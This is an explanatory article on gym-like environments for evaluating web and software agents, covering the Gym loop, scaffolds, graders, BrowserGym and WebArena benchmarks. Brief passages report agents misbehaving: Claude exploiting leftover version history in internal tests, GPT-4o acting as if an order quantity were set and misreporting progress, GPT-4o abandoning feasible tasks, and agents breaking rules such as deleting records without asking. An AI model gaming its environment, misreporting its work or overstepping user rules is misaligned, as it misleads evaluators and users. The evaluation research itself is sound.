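# Gym-Like Environments for Testing Web, AI Research and Software-Engineering Agents

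## What a gym-like environment is

A gym-like environment is a software world in which an AI agent attempts a task step by step and receives a grade for what it achieved. The name comes from OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put Atari games, board games, simulated robots and small control problems behind one interface, so that a researcher could write a learning algorithm once and try it on all of them. The Farama Foundation maintains the current version of that interface, a library called Gymnasium.

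Researchers have since applied the idea to agents built on language models. BrowserGym gives such an agent a web browser to operate. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) extended it to cover several existing benchmarks. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent machine-learning research tasks to work on through a command line. SWE-Gym, from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is a collection of real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests for changes) with runnable tests, meant for training software-engineering agents.

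### The loop

Two calls do most of the work. `reset` puts the environment in its starting state and returns a first observation. `step` takes one action, carries it out and returns what followed. According to the Farama Foundation's *Env* documentation, `step` returns five things: the next observation, a reward (a number), two yes-or-no flags named `terminated` and `truncated`, and a dictionary of diagnostic information. A whole episode, from reset to termination, fits in a few lines of Python:

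```
observation, info = env.reset(seed=7)
finished = False
while not finished:
    action = agent.act(observation)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    finished = terminated or truncated
env.close()
```

In a hypothetical episode, a user of a small booking program has complained that 29 February 2028 is missing. The function in `dates.py` that returns the length of a month gives February 28 days in every year. The environment is a container, an isolated copy of the program with everything it needs to run, and the agent has thirty steps.

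| Call | Action | Observation | Reward | Terminated | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reset | none | the complaint and a list of files | none | none | none |
| step 1 | print `dates.py` | the text of the file | 0 | no | no |
| step 2 | replace one line with the leap-year rule | confirmation that the file has changed | 0 | no | no |
| step 3 | run the project's own tests | all pass | 0 | no | no |
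| step 4 | submit | confirmation of receipt | 1 | yes | no |

The final reward comes from tests that the agent never saw. One of them checks the number of days in February 2100. The year 2100 is divisible by four but is not a leap year. If the agent had written a rule that checks only for divisibility by four, the project's own tests would still have passed, but the last row would show a reward of 0.

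If the agent had gone on printing files until its thirtieth step, the episode would have ended with `truncated` set to yes and `terminated` to no. The original Gym had a single flag, `done`, for both endings. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why that caused trouble. Many learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and correct the estimate after each step towards a target:

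target = r + (1 − terminated) × γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, γ a discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. When an episode really ends, no more reward follows, so the last term drops out. When a time limit cuts the episode off, the term should stay, because the agent could have carried on. Code that looked only at `done` dropped the term in both cases. In July 2022 the foundation checked the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard algorithm of this kind, and found that only one handled the two cases correctly.

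### The decision process behind the loop

In reinforcement learning, such a setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent then receives a reward and an observation, which usually shows only part of the new state. A POMDP is written as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, μ), and each symbol has a counterpart in the repair of `dates.py`.

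| Symbol | Meaning | In the episode |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | all files and running programs in the container, the text on the terminal, the hidden tests |
| A | the possible actions | any command line, and "submit" |
| T(s, a) | the probabilities of the next state, given state and action | after step 2: the same container with one line changed, almost certainly |
| R(s, a, s′) | the reward for a move from s to s′ | 1 if the agent submits and the hidden tests pass, otherwise 0 |
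| Ω | the possible observations | any text the terminal can show |
| O(s) | the probabilities of an observation, given the state | whatever the last command printed |
| μ | the probabilities of the starting state | one fixed snapshot, with probability 1 |

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) matches the symbols to the calls. `reset` draws a state from μ and returns an observation of it. `step` draws the next state from T and returns an observation from O and the reward from R. Termination has no symbol, and theory usually represents it as a state that the environment never leaves and that gives no reward. Truncation is not part of the formalism.

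Partial observability is especially important for a software agent. The agent in the example sees one file at a time and never sees the hidden tests, so its next action has to depend on the history of everything it has observed and done, h = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …). With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward of an episode is the probability of success. The success rate over N tasks estimates the average (p₁ + … + p_N)/N, where pᵢ is the agent's chance of success on task i. This estimate is fairly noisy with one episode per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 episodes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run.

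In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) divide the tuple into a world, made up of the states, actions and transitions, and a task, made up of the reward, the starting state and the stopping rule. The booking program could support a hundred tasks, each with its own complaint and its own tests. Luo and colleagues also warn that many modern environments, especially those with language, memory or tools, violate the Markov assumption that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Since nobody writes out T for a web server, the formalism is useful here mostly as a checklist of what an environment's builder has to specify: where an episode starts, what the agent may do, what it gets to see, and what earns the reward.

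### Model, scaffold, runner, environment, grader

Testing a model involves at least four other pieces of software. The model turns text, and sometimes images, into text. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control code around the model. It assembles what the model reads, extracts commands from what the model writes, and shortens the history when it grows too long. A runner launches the episodes, enforces time and memory limits, and records the results. The environment holds the files or websites and carries out the actions. The grader determines whether the agent did the task. It is strictly part of the environment, but is named separately here because it can fail in different ways. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader should check whether a reservation exists in the database.

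The literature uses the word "harness" inconsistently. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses it for the scaffold, whereas Anthropic distinguishes an "agent harness" (the scaffold) from an "evaluation harness" (the runner).

The model receives c(h), where h is the history and c is the selection and formatting the scaffold applies to it. Changing c therefore turns the same model into a different agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the relation in much the same way. It cites Claude Opus 4.5's results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, which were 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The six leading models in the standardised scaffold were within 4.9 points of one another. From such cases, the paper concludes that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice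 among comparable models.

A more careful experiment suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Most of the published gaps come from single runs, which can vary by several points. Liu and Han tested seven models with three widely used scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, then reran the same combinations unchanged. No scaffold led consistently. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with no change. Some pairings did show large effects. The scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 with another. A good scaffold therefore doesn't add a fixed number of points, and no correction can turn a combined score into a score for the model alone.

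*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) reaches a compatible result statistically. It analyses 22 benchmarks and measures reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, and even infinitely many similar tasks would raise that by at most about 0.10, because there are too few scaffolds.

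The remaining parts of the environment also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same model, scaffold and tasks when only the containers' memory and processing limits changed. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, was 6 points higher with the loosest limits than with the tightest. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The same model scored 95% after repairs to the grading and tasks and a move to a less restrictive scaffold. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the increase came from fixing the grader.

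### Datasets, benchmarks and training environments

A static dataset pairs questions with stored answers, and a scorer grades the model's output directly. An interactive benchmark gives the agent an environment to act in and grades the resulting state. A training environment offers the same interaction, but a learning algorithm uses the reward to change the model. Pan and colleagues point out that the training portion of the original SWE-bench has 19,008 issues with their solutions but no working installations or tests to run, so a model can learn from it only by imitation. SWE-Gym has only 2,438 issues, but each comes with a container and tests, so an agent can try, fail and learn from the result. Pan and colleagues took these issues from different repositories than SWE-bench did, to keep training and test material separate. MLE-Dojo similarly offers more than 200 competition problems in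 machine-learning engineering on which an agent can experiment and debug over many steps, whereas earlier benchmarks often allowed a single attempt.

The shared interface mainly saves work. If N agents and M benchmarks each have their own conventions, connecting them can take up to N × M adapters, whereas N + M are enough with a shared interface. Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026) count over 300 agent benchmarks in *CUBE*, a proposal for a common packaging standard, and call the work of connecting them an "integration tax". Gym also introduced strict versioning. When an environment's behaviour changes, so does the number in its name, which helps prevent accidental comparisons between results from different versions.

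Environments with the same interface can still differ in difficulty and in the quality of their grading. Two agents in the same environment may also see different things. For example, BrowserGym returns the page's underlying structure, a simplified outline made for accessibility software, and a screenshot at each step, and each agent's scaffold can use any of these.

### When the agent is a language model

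In CartPole, a classic Gym problem about balancing a pole, an observation is four numbers and there are two possible actions. A language model reads pages of text or looks at screenshots, and its action is a string it writes. Gymnasium can declare a space of strings, but the declaration doesn't specify which strings have an effect, and many do nothing or fail. Environments for language models therefore return errors so the agent can use them as information. When an agent in BrowserGym clicks a button hidden behind a menu, the next observation includes the error message, and the agent can try something else.

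Timing also differs. In the classic loop, everything waits until `step` returns, which matters little when a step takes a fraction of a millisecond. Lacoste and colleagues give the example of a three-second web search, during which the agent could be planning or running other tools. Some newer benchmarks require this overlap, which the plain `step` call doesn't support.

An episode can also end before it reaches its step limit, because it hits a limit on time or output or because its history no longer fits into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Liu and Han counted attempts that hit such a limit like any others, and most of those failed, but they excluded attempts that an infrastructure fault had ended. Another evaluator could reasonably choose otherwise and get a different success rate from the same episodes.

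The biggest practical difference is the reset. A program can return a simulated pole to its starting position by overwriting a few numbers. Resetting a real shop website also means dealing with the orders in its database, and resetting a repository means dealing with its caches and logs. SWE-bench needs only a fresh container for each task. WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, uses one set of sites for all its tasks and recommends running the tasks one after another. OSWorld, which tests agents on a full desktop, needs over 20 gigabytes of memory per agent and restores a snapshot of the machine at each reset. A careless reset can raise or lower scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage by examining the version history left by earlier attempts. The `seed` in the code above doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the environment's own random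 numbers, not the model's sampling or anything on a remote server.

### Realism, task coverage and the order of work

Two properties determine how well a score generalizes beyond the environment. Realism is how closely the world, task, tools, grading and time scale match those of the work the environment stands for. Task coverage is how much of the variety of that work the tasks include. The repair of `dates.py` is realistic in its tools, since programmers do use a command line and tests. It is much less realistic in its time scale, which is a matter of minutes, and in its task, because the complaint nearly identifies the faulty line. Adding a thousand more faults in date functions would make the success rate more precise but barely increase coverage. Greater realism can reduce coverage, because a lifelike world with accounts, databases and several programs takes longer to build and reset,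 which tends to mean fewer kinds of task.

A user first chooses an environment, based on the kind of work and whether the aim is to test an agent or train one. The user then fixes the scaffold, limits and versions, and repeats the run enough times to learn how much the score varies between identical runs. The next step is to check the grader, which requires reading some episodes in full, including successful ones. When a strong model fails a task in every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model. If the grader is faulty, the user fixes it and grades the episodes again. The last step is to judge realism and coverage, though the user should also take a first look at both when choosing the environment.

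## BrowserGym: one interface for web tasks

BrowserGym gives an agent a web browser and a chat window for exchanging messages with a user. It implements `reset` and `step` by running Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome builds on, and operating it through Playwright, a Microsoft library for controlling browsers from code. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserGym together with a benchmark of office tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use for IT support, human resources and customer service. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues later added AgentLab, a companion package for running experiments.

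### What the agent observes

The agent receives its instruction, such as upvoting the first post on a forum, in two fields. `goal_object` holds the goal, and `chat_messages` holds the conversation so far. BrowserGym also copies the goal into the chat as a user message. Both fields can contain images as well as text, so the goal can be to find a pair of shoes like the ones in a photograph. Only the chat grows during an episode. None of the web benchmarks available in 2024 used the growing chat, but a person working with an agent live would. The example in BrowserGym's *Usage* guide opens a start page and waits for someone to type a request.

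`open_pages_urls` and `open_pages_titles` list the address and title of every open tab or pop-up window, and `active_page_index` marks the current one. The page fields below describe only that page.

`dom_object` is the document object model (DOM), the tree of HTML elements that a browser builds from a page. It covers nearly everything on the page, including a great deal of layout and styling that has no bearing on the task. `axtree_object` is the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers produce for screen readers, with the role, name and state of each element. BrowserGym returns both as structured objects and leaves it to the scaffold to turn them into text. For the upvote button, the result might be:

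```
DOM:                 <button bid="169" type="submit" class="vote up" title="Upvote">...</button>
accessibility tree:  [169] button 'Upvote', visible, clickable
```

The number 169 is the button's BrowserGym identifier, or `bid`. BrowserGym writes a different `bid` into every element, so the agent can refer to this button rather than the identical ones beside other posts.

The observation also includes each element's bounding box, in the form (left, top, width, height), and a visibility ratio between 0 and 1. If the button's box is (113, 189, 16, 16), an agent can click its centre at (113 + 16/2, 189 + 16/2) = (121, 197). `screenshot` is an image of the page as the browser displays it, including details the two trees leave out, such as colours, the content of pictures, and elements that cover one another. The image uses the same coordinates as the boxes, so a scaffold can draw boxes and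 identifiers onto it. This technique, Set-of-Marks, lets a model refer to an element in the image by its identifier.

According to Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, an accessibility tree can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a raw DOM can exceed a million. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) reports that a single BrowserGym observation routinely exceeds 20,000. GenericAgent, AgentLab's default scaffold, normally leaves out the HTML and caps the prompt at 40,000 tokens. When the prompt is too long, it can drop earlier steps or cut the page from the bottom, so a button in the environment's observation may not reach the model.

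The observation also doesn't include earlier pages. If the agent reads an address on one page and has to type it into another, the scaffold must save the address.

Giving an agent more information about the page doesn't reliably help. Drouin and colleagues tested GPT-4o with individual features switched on and off. Adding bounding boxes and coordinate-based actions raised its success rate on MiniWoB, a set of small single-page exercises, from 68.2% to 72.6%. On WorkArena the rate fell from 45.5% to 41.2%, but the standard errors were about 2 points, so the drop could be noise. Adding a screenshot with Set-of-Marks changed the success rate by less than 2 points on each of three benchmarks. Newer models probably make better use of images, so the screenshot result may no longer hold.

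### Why an error doesn't end the episode

The last field, `last_action_error`, gives the agent the error message from a failed action. Playwright raises an exception when it can't carry out an action, such as a click on a disabled button. The exception would normally stop a Python program, but BrowserGym catches it and continues.

A browser usually keeps working after a failed click, and people often misclick and try again. If the first error ended the episode, the success rate would mostly measure how rarely an agent misclicks, and agents that recover well would get no credit for it. An error still uses up one of the agent's steps.

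Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe two attempts at the same WorkArena task, ordering six laptops with certain software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet clicked a checkbox for Adobe Acrobat and got an error because the checkbox's label intercepted the click. It then clicked the label instead and completed the order. GPT-4o tried to set the quantity by clicking the "6" in a drop-down list, which failed because the list required the `select_option` action. GPT-4o then reasoned as if the quantity were already six and ordered one laptop.

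The field covers only actions that the browser couldn't perform. If the agent clicks the wrong button and the click works, `last_action_error` stays empty.

### What the agent can do

At the lowest level, an action in BrowserGym is a piece of Python code. The code can use a Playwright object named `page`, a function that sends a message to the user, and a function that reports the task as infeasible. To upvote every post on the page in a single step, an agent could write:

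```
for button in page.get_by_role("button", name="Upvote").all():
    button.click()
```

By default, however, the agent writes one call from a fixed list of high-level primitives, such as `click("169")`. These primitives fall into five groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Elements, by identifier | `click`, `fill`, `select_option`, `hover`, `press`, `drag_and_drop`, `upload_file` |
| Screen positions and keys | `mouse_click(121, 197)`, `mouse_drag_and_drop`, `keyboard_type` |
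| Tabs | `new_tab`, `tab_close`, `tab_focus` |
| Navigation | `goto`, `go_back`, `go_forward` |
| Other | `scroll`, `noop` (wait), `send_msg_to_user`, `report_infeasible` |

A function called `action_mapping` connects the primitives to the underlying Python. It parses the string the agent wrote and returns trusted Playwright code for the environment to run. If the string doesn't parse or names an unavailable action, the function raises an error, which the agent receives in the same way as a failed click. A companion method, `describe()`, writes the list of available actions for the prompt, so that the model's instructions match what the environment accepts. Users can narrow the action space just by supplying another mapping. Hugging Face's *BrowserGym Environment*, a wrapper for training models, exposes only `click`, `fill`, `send_keys`, `scroll` and `noop`.

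Raw Python is far more expressive than primitives, and can loop over a hundred rows of a table or run JavaScript inside the page. But it often depends on knowing how the page's HTML is organised, and it means running untrusted code on the machine that hosts the browser. Primitives remove that danger and make episodes easier to read and compare, though an ordinary `click` can still delete a customer record or place an order. For its self-hosted and ServiceNow benchmarks, BrowserGym also restricts which addresses an agent can visit.

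Some evidence suggests that a narrow action space lowers performance considerably. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which agents that called a website's API clearly outperformed browser agents on WebArena, and agents working from a terminal matched or beat agents that used the graphical interface on office tasks. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 300 tasks across 20 self-hosted web applications. Two coding agents, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, completed 62.3% of the tasks. The best GenericAgent configurations completed 30.3%, but they ran on different models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma4 31B), so the gap combines the effects of scaffold and model.

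Whether to give an agent more freedom depends on the purpose of the test. An agent that changes an order through an API has completed the task, but the episode doesn't show whether it could have done so through the website.

### Writing a task

A BrowserGym task needs two methods. `setup` brings the browser to the starting point and returns the goal. `validate` runs after every action and returns a reward, a flag for whether the task is over, and optionally a message to add to the chat as if a user had written it. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Einstein. Slightly adapted, their task looks like this:

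```
class EinsteinTask(AbstractBrowserTask):

    def setup(self, page):
        page.goto("https://www.google.com")
        goal = "In what year was Albert Einstein born?"
        return goal

    def validate(self, page, chat_messages):
        last = chat_messages[-1]
        done = last["role"] == "assistant"
        reward = 1 if done and "1879" in last["message"] else 0
        return reward, done, ""

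register_task("einstein", EinsteinTask)
env = gym.make("browsergym/einstein")
```

While the agent types into the search box and opens pages, the last message in the chat is still the user's question, so `done` is false and the reward is 0. Once the agent sends "1879", the episode ends with a reward of 1. Sending "I'll look that up" first also ends the episode, but with a reward of 0, because any message from the agent counts as its answer.

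The check only looks for four characters in a row, so it accepts some wrong answers. The table compares it with a stricter grader that accepts only the bare year.

| Agent's message | Correct? | Contains "1879" | Equals "1879" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Einstein was born in 1879. | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Einstein was born in 1880, not 1879. | no | 1 | 0 |
| Otto Hahn was born in 1879. I found no date for Einstein. | no | 1 | 0 |
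| eighteen seventy-nine | yes | 0 | 0 |

The loose check produces two false positives and one false negative. The strict check has no false positives, but it rejects two of the three correct answers. The simplest fix is to keep the strict check and change the goal to "Reply with the year only, in digits", so that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as the agent's mistake. WorkArena's question-answering task instead uses a list of acceptable variants, so "85%" also passes where the answer is "8.5/10". WebArena sends some answers to GPT-3.5, which judges whether they mean the same thing as the reference answer.

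When a task changes something on a website, `validate` can check the change itself instead of relying on the agent's message. If a WorkArena task requires a new record, for example, `validate` queries the database for entries the agent created and compares their values with the expected ones. The first version of BrowserGym, as Drouin and colleagues describe it, also had a `teardown` method that removed whatever the task created and an optional `cheat` method that completed the task with a fixed script. Running `cheat` and then `validate` is an easy way to confirm that a task is possible and that its grader accepts at least one correct solution.

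### The benchmarks in the collection

BrowserGym began with MiniWoB, WebArena and the first level of WorkArena. By the end of 2024 it covered six benchmark families, with WorkArena divided into three levels. The template counts for WebArena and VisualWebArena come from Kerboua and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Size | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | small exercises on one page, such as clicking a given button | 125 templates | 10 |
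| WebArena | everyday tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop and a forum | 812 instances from 241 templates | 30 |
| VisualWebArena | similar tasks that depend on images | 910 instances from 233 templates | 30 |
| WorkArena level 1 | single operations in ServiceNow, such as filling in a form | 19,912 instances from 33 templates | 30 |
| WorkArena level 2 | longer workflows with the steps spelled out | 341 templates | 50 |
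| WorkArena level 3 | longer workflows with less explicit instructions | 341 templates | 50 |
| WebLINX | predicting a person's next action in a recorded session | 31,586 recorded actions | 1 |
| AssistantBench | time-consuming research questions on the open web | 214 questions | 30 |

Developers can add a benchmark without changing BrowserGym itself. TimeWarp, for example, is a separate package with four environments (a wiki, a web shop, a news site and a home page). After installing and importing it, a user can open its first task with `gym.make("browsergym/timewarp.1")`. WebArena Verified, a revision of WebArena's tasks and graders, is another addition.

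WebArena-Pro follows BrowserGym's conventions and extends them to audio and video. Audio and video sources appear as entries in the accessibility tree, and agents can use four new actions on them. `transcribe` returns the text of a stretch of audio, and `extract_frames` returns still images from a video. Models that can process audio or video directly can use `listen` and `watch`. Kerboua and colleagues designed 79 of WebArena-Pro's 300 tasks to require audio or video.

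### The 2024 experiment

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues used the collection to test six models with the same scaffold, GenericAgent: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, and the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. GenericAgent prompted each model for one action at a time, showing it the accessibility tree, its previous actions and its earlier reasoning. If the scaffold couldn't parse a reply, the model got up to four attempts before the task counted as failed. Only VisualWebArena used screenshots, and only Claude and the two GPT-4o models were tested on it.

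The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the models, along with the cost of Claude's episodes. The WebLINX figures are average partial scores instead of success rates.

| Benchmark | Episodes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Claude's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | 625 | 69.8 | 63.8 | 67.8 | $23 |
| WebArena | 812 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 28.6 | $139 |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | 21.0 | 26.7 | not run | $135 |
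| WorkArena level 1 | 330 | 56.4 | 45.5 | 56.7 | $100 |
| WorkArena level 2 | 235 | 39.1 | 8.5 | 14.9 | $299 |
| WorkArena level 3 | 235 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | $192 |
| WebLINX | 2,650 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.5 | $105 |
| AssistantBench | 181 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.9 | $37 |

The most striking result is Claude's 39.1% on WorkArena level 2, against 8.5% for GPT-4o. The standard errors are 3.2 and 1.8 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues suggest that it came from Anthropic's training of the model for computer use. Claude's lead on WebArena is much less certain, at 4.8 points with a standard error of about 1.7 on each score. To save money, the researchers ran only Claude on WorkArena level 3 and either carried over the other models' zeros from earlier work or assumed them.

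Claude's episodes cost about $1,030 in all, most of it for reading pages. Excluding VisualWebArena, they used 276 million input tokens and 4.4 million output tokens, so input made up about 93% of the cost even at a fifth of the price per token. The average level 2 episode took 34 steps and cost $1.27. That is roughly $3.26 per completed task, compared with about $0.47 on WebArena.

The AssistantBench scores are low partly because the evaluation used one general scaffold, GenericAgent, for every benchmark, and it wasn't designed for searching the open web. The best system on AssistantBench's own leaderboard scored 27% at the time.

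### Scores since then

Later results with GenericAgent are much higher on most of these benchmarks. In *new-results*, the contributor jaiswala uploaded scores from August 2025 to BrowserGym's official leaderboard, including several for GPT-5. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) evaluated Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best in 2024 | Later score | Model | Source | Conditions |
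|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | 69.8 | 74.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | Lù and Reddy | 125 tasks |
| WebArena | 36.2 | 51.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Lù and Reddy | 381 of 812 tasks |
| VisualWebArena | 26.7 | 49.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | Lù and Reddy | 449 of 910 tasks |
| WorkArena level 1 | 56.7 | 79.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | Lù and Reddy | 330 episodes |
| WorkArena level 2 | 39.1 | 69.4 | GPT-5 | jaiswala | standard protocol |
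| WorkArena level 3 | 0.4 | 11.5 | GPT-5 | jaiswala | 100 steps, not 50 |

Test conditions matter when comparing these scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 41.6% on level 2, well below GPT-5, but on a set of 185 tasks and with different settings. GPT-5 scored 79.1% on level 1 with a limit of 30 steps. Its leaderboard entry marks this as a departure from a standard of 15, although the 2024 paper lists the limit as 30.

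MiniWoB scores have hardly risen, even though its tasks are the simplest. GPT-5 scored 71.5%, less than 2 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in 2024. The scaffold is a likely reason, because GenericAgent had no screenshots in the leaderboard runs and could act only on element identifiers, while some MiniWoB tasks require clicking a particular position inside a drawing.

Specialised systems do better still on WebArena. In October 2026, Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks published results, ranked WebTactix first with 74.3%. WebTactix combines the model DeepSeek-V3.2 with a search over possible plans. Its score leaves out 13 tasks with no valid result, and counting them as failures would lower it to 73.2%. OpAgent (71.6%) and ColorBrowserAgent (71.2%) follow. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, treats such scores as results of a model and scaffold together, since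 these systems add search, memory or specially trained components. All three systems date from between December 2025 and February 2026, so they don't show what the newest models can do. Small models have also caught up with the 2024 leaders. Lù and Reddy trained a 9-billion-parameter model on successful episodes by Gemini 3 Pro, and it reached 41.5% on WebArena. Those episodes took place on WebArena's own websites, though with different tasks.

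Princeton University's *AssistantBench Leaderboard* ranks OpenAI's o3 first, with 38.8% from a single run in a scaffold called Browser-Use. That is more than five times the best GenericAgent score of 2024, but the two results used different models and scaffolds.

### Limits of the interface

BrowserGym keeps the classic synchronous loop, which involves waiting at each step. In the 2024 experiment, a WebArena step took 12.2 seconds on average, including 7.6 seconds for the environment. Such delays rule out tasks that need several quick actions in succession. The page also keeps running while the model generates its reply, so a notification or countdown may have changed it by the time the action arrives. Scaffolds can save time by letting the model send several actions at once, but the model then chooses the later actions without seeing what the first one did.

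Sites on the open web try to keep automated visitors out with CAPTCHAs, limits on requests from one address, and analysis of how visitors behave. AssistantBench is the only benchmark in the 2024 collection exposed to these defenses. An agent may fail there because a site blocked it, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish such cases from questions the agent couldn't answer.

WebLINX fits the interface only formally, because it is a static dataset of recorded human sessions. BrowserGym turns each recorded action into a one-step episode. The agent sees the page as the person saw it, proposes an action, and receives partial credit for how closely it matches the person's action. The proposed action has no effect on any website, so the agent can't recover from a mistake. An action that would have worked equally well can also score poorly if it differs from the person's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's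 score of 13.7 on WebLINX therefore measures how closely its actions match people's, not the share of tasks it completed, and averaging it with scores from the other benchmarks would produce a number with no clear meaning.

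## Choosing the websites an agent is tested on

Anyone who builds a web benchmark has to choose between sites they control and sites people use. A researcher can reset a shop on their own server to the same state before every episode, but they can't reset Amazon. Most benchmarks fall between these extremes, and this section covers them from least to most lifelike.

### Small synthetic pages

Researchers wrote each MiniWoB page for a single exercise, so reloading it resets everything. Such pages are good for testing whether an agent can operate a given control, because little else can go wrong. But they leave out most of what makes web tasks hard, such as finding the right item among thousands or carrying information from one site to another.

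### WebArena and other replicas

To choose sites for *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories. Four kinds of site stood out: shops, forums, software development platforms, and content management systems. They set up one of each from open-source software, then added a map and an encyclopedia.

| Site | Software | Content |
|---|---|---|
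| Shop | Adobe Magento | about 90,000 products |
| Forum | Postmill, which resembles Reddit | 95 forums with 127,390 posts |
| Software development | GitLab | 300 repositories |
| Shop administration | Magento's admin portal | Magento's own sample data |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | the northeastern United States |
| Encyclopedia | Kiwix, an offline reader | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

Most of the content comes from real sites. The agent starts logged in as a user with a history. On the shopping site, for example, this user has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so a question about when they last bought shampoo has an answer.

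Zhou and colleagues wrote WebArena's tasks themselves, as templates with blanks, such as `create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one`. Filling in the blanks of the 241 templates produced 812 task instances. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues count all 812 as templates in their benchmark table, which makes WebArena look more than three times as varied as it is. Instances of one template can still differ in difficulty. Copying one named repository on GitLab takes a few clicks, while copying all of Facebook's repositories means repeating those clicks many times. In an analysis of 61 templates, GPT-4 completed every instance of only four.

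Some tasks are impossible on purpose, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent should say so. When the prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.7% to 14.4%.

Five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and completed 133, a human success rate of 78.24%. They took 110 seconds per task on average. About half of their failures were fairly minor, such as giving a customer's name but not the email address. The success rate, often treated as a ceiling, is a rough estimate. Its standard error is about 3 points, the sample leaves out 71 templates, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that people with other backgrounds might perform differently, since many tasks require specialist knowledge. The best published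 agent scores, at about 74% on nearly the full set of tasks, are too close to the human rate to show whether agents have caught up with people.

To reset a site, the user deletes its container and starts a new one from the original image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Replicas are therefore suitable for testing actions that would do damage on a live site. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel et al., 2026) uses WebArena's GitLab and shop administration sites, adds a customer-management system, and attaches rules to 375 tasks. One such rule is that the agent must ask the user before deleting a record. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule.

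Other benchmarks reuse WebArena's sites or its method. VisualWebArena applies the method to tasks such as comparing product photos. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses WebArena's own sites for tedious work such as collecting large amounts of information from many pages. Stored answers to such tasks would soon be wrong on a live shop, where product listings and review counts change often.

REAL has 11 replicas of commercial sites, including Omnizon, Udriver and NetworkIn, which stand in for Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn. According to *WAREX* (2025), the replicas run on a public hosting service, so users don't have to install anything. The survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) describes them as deterministic snapshots, meaning their content doesn't change between episodes. REAL has 112 everyday tasks. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents*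 (2025) puts the best early scores with simple scaffolds at about 41%.

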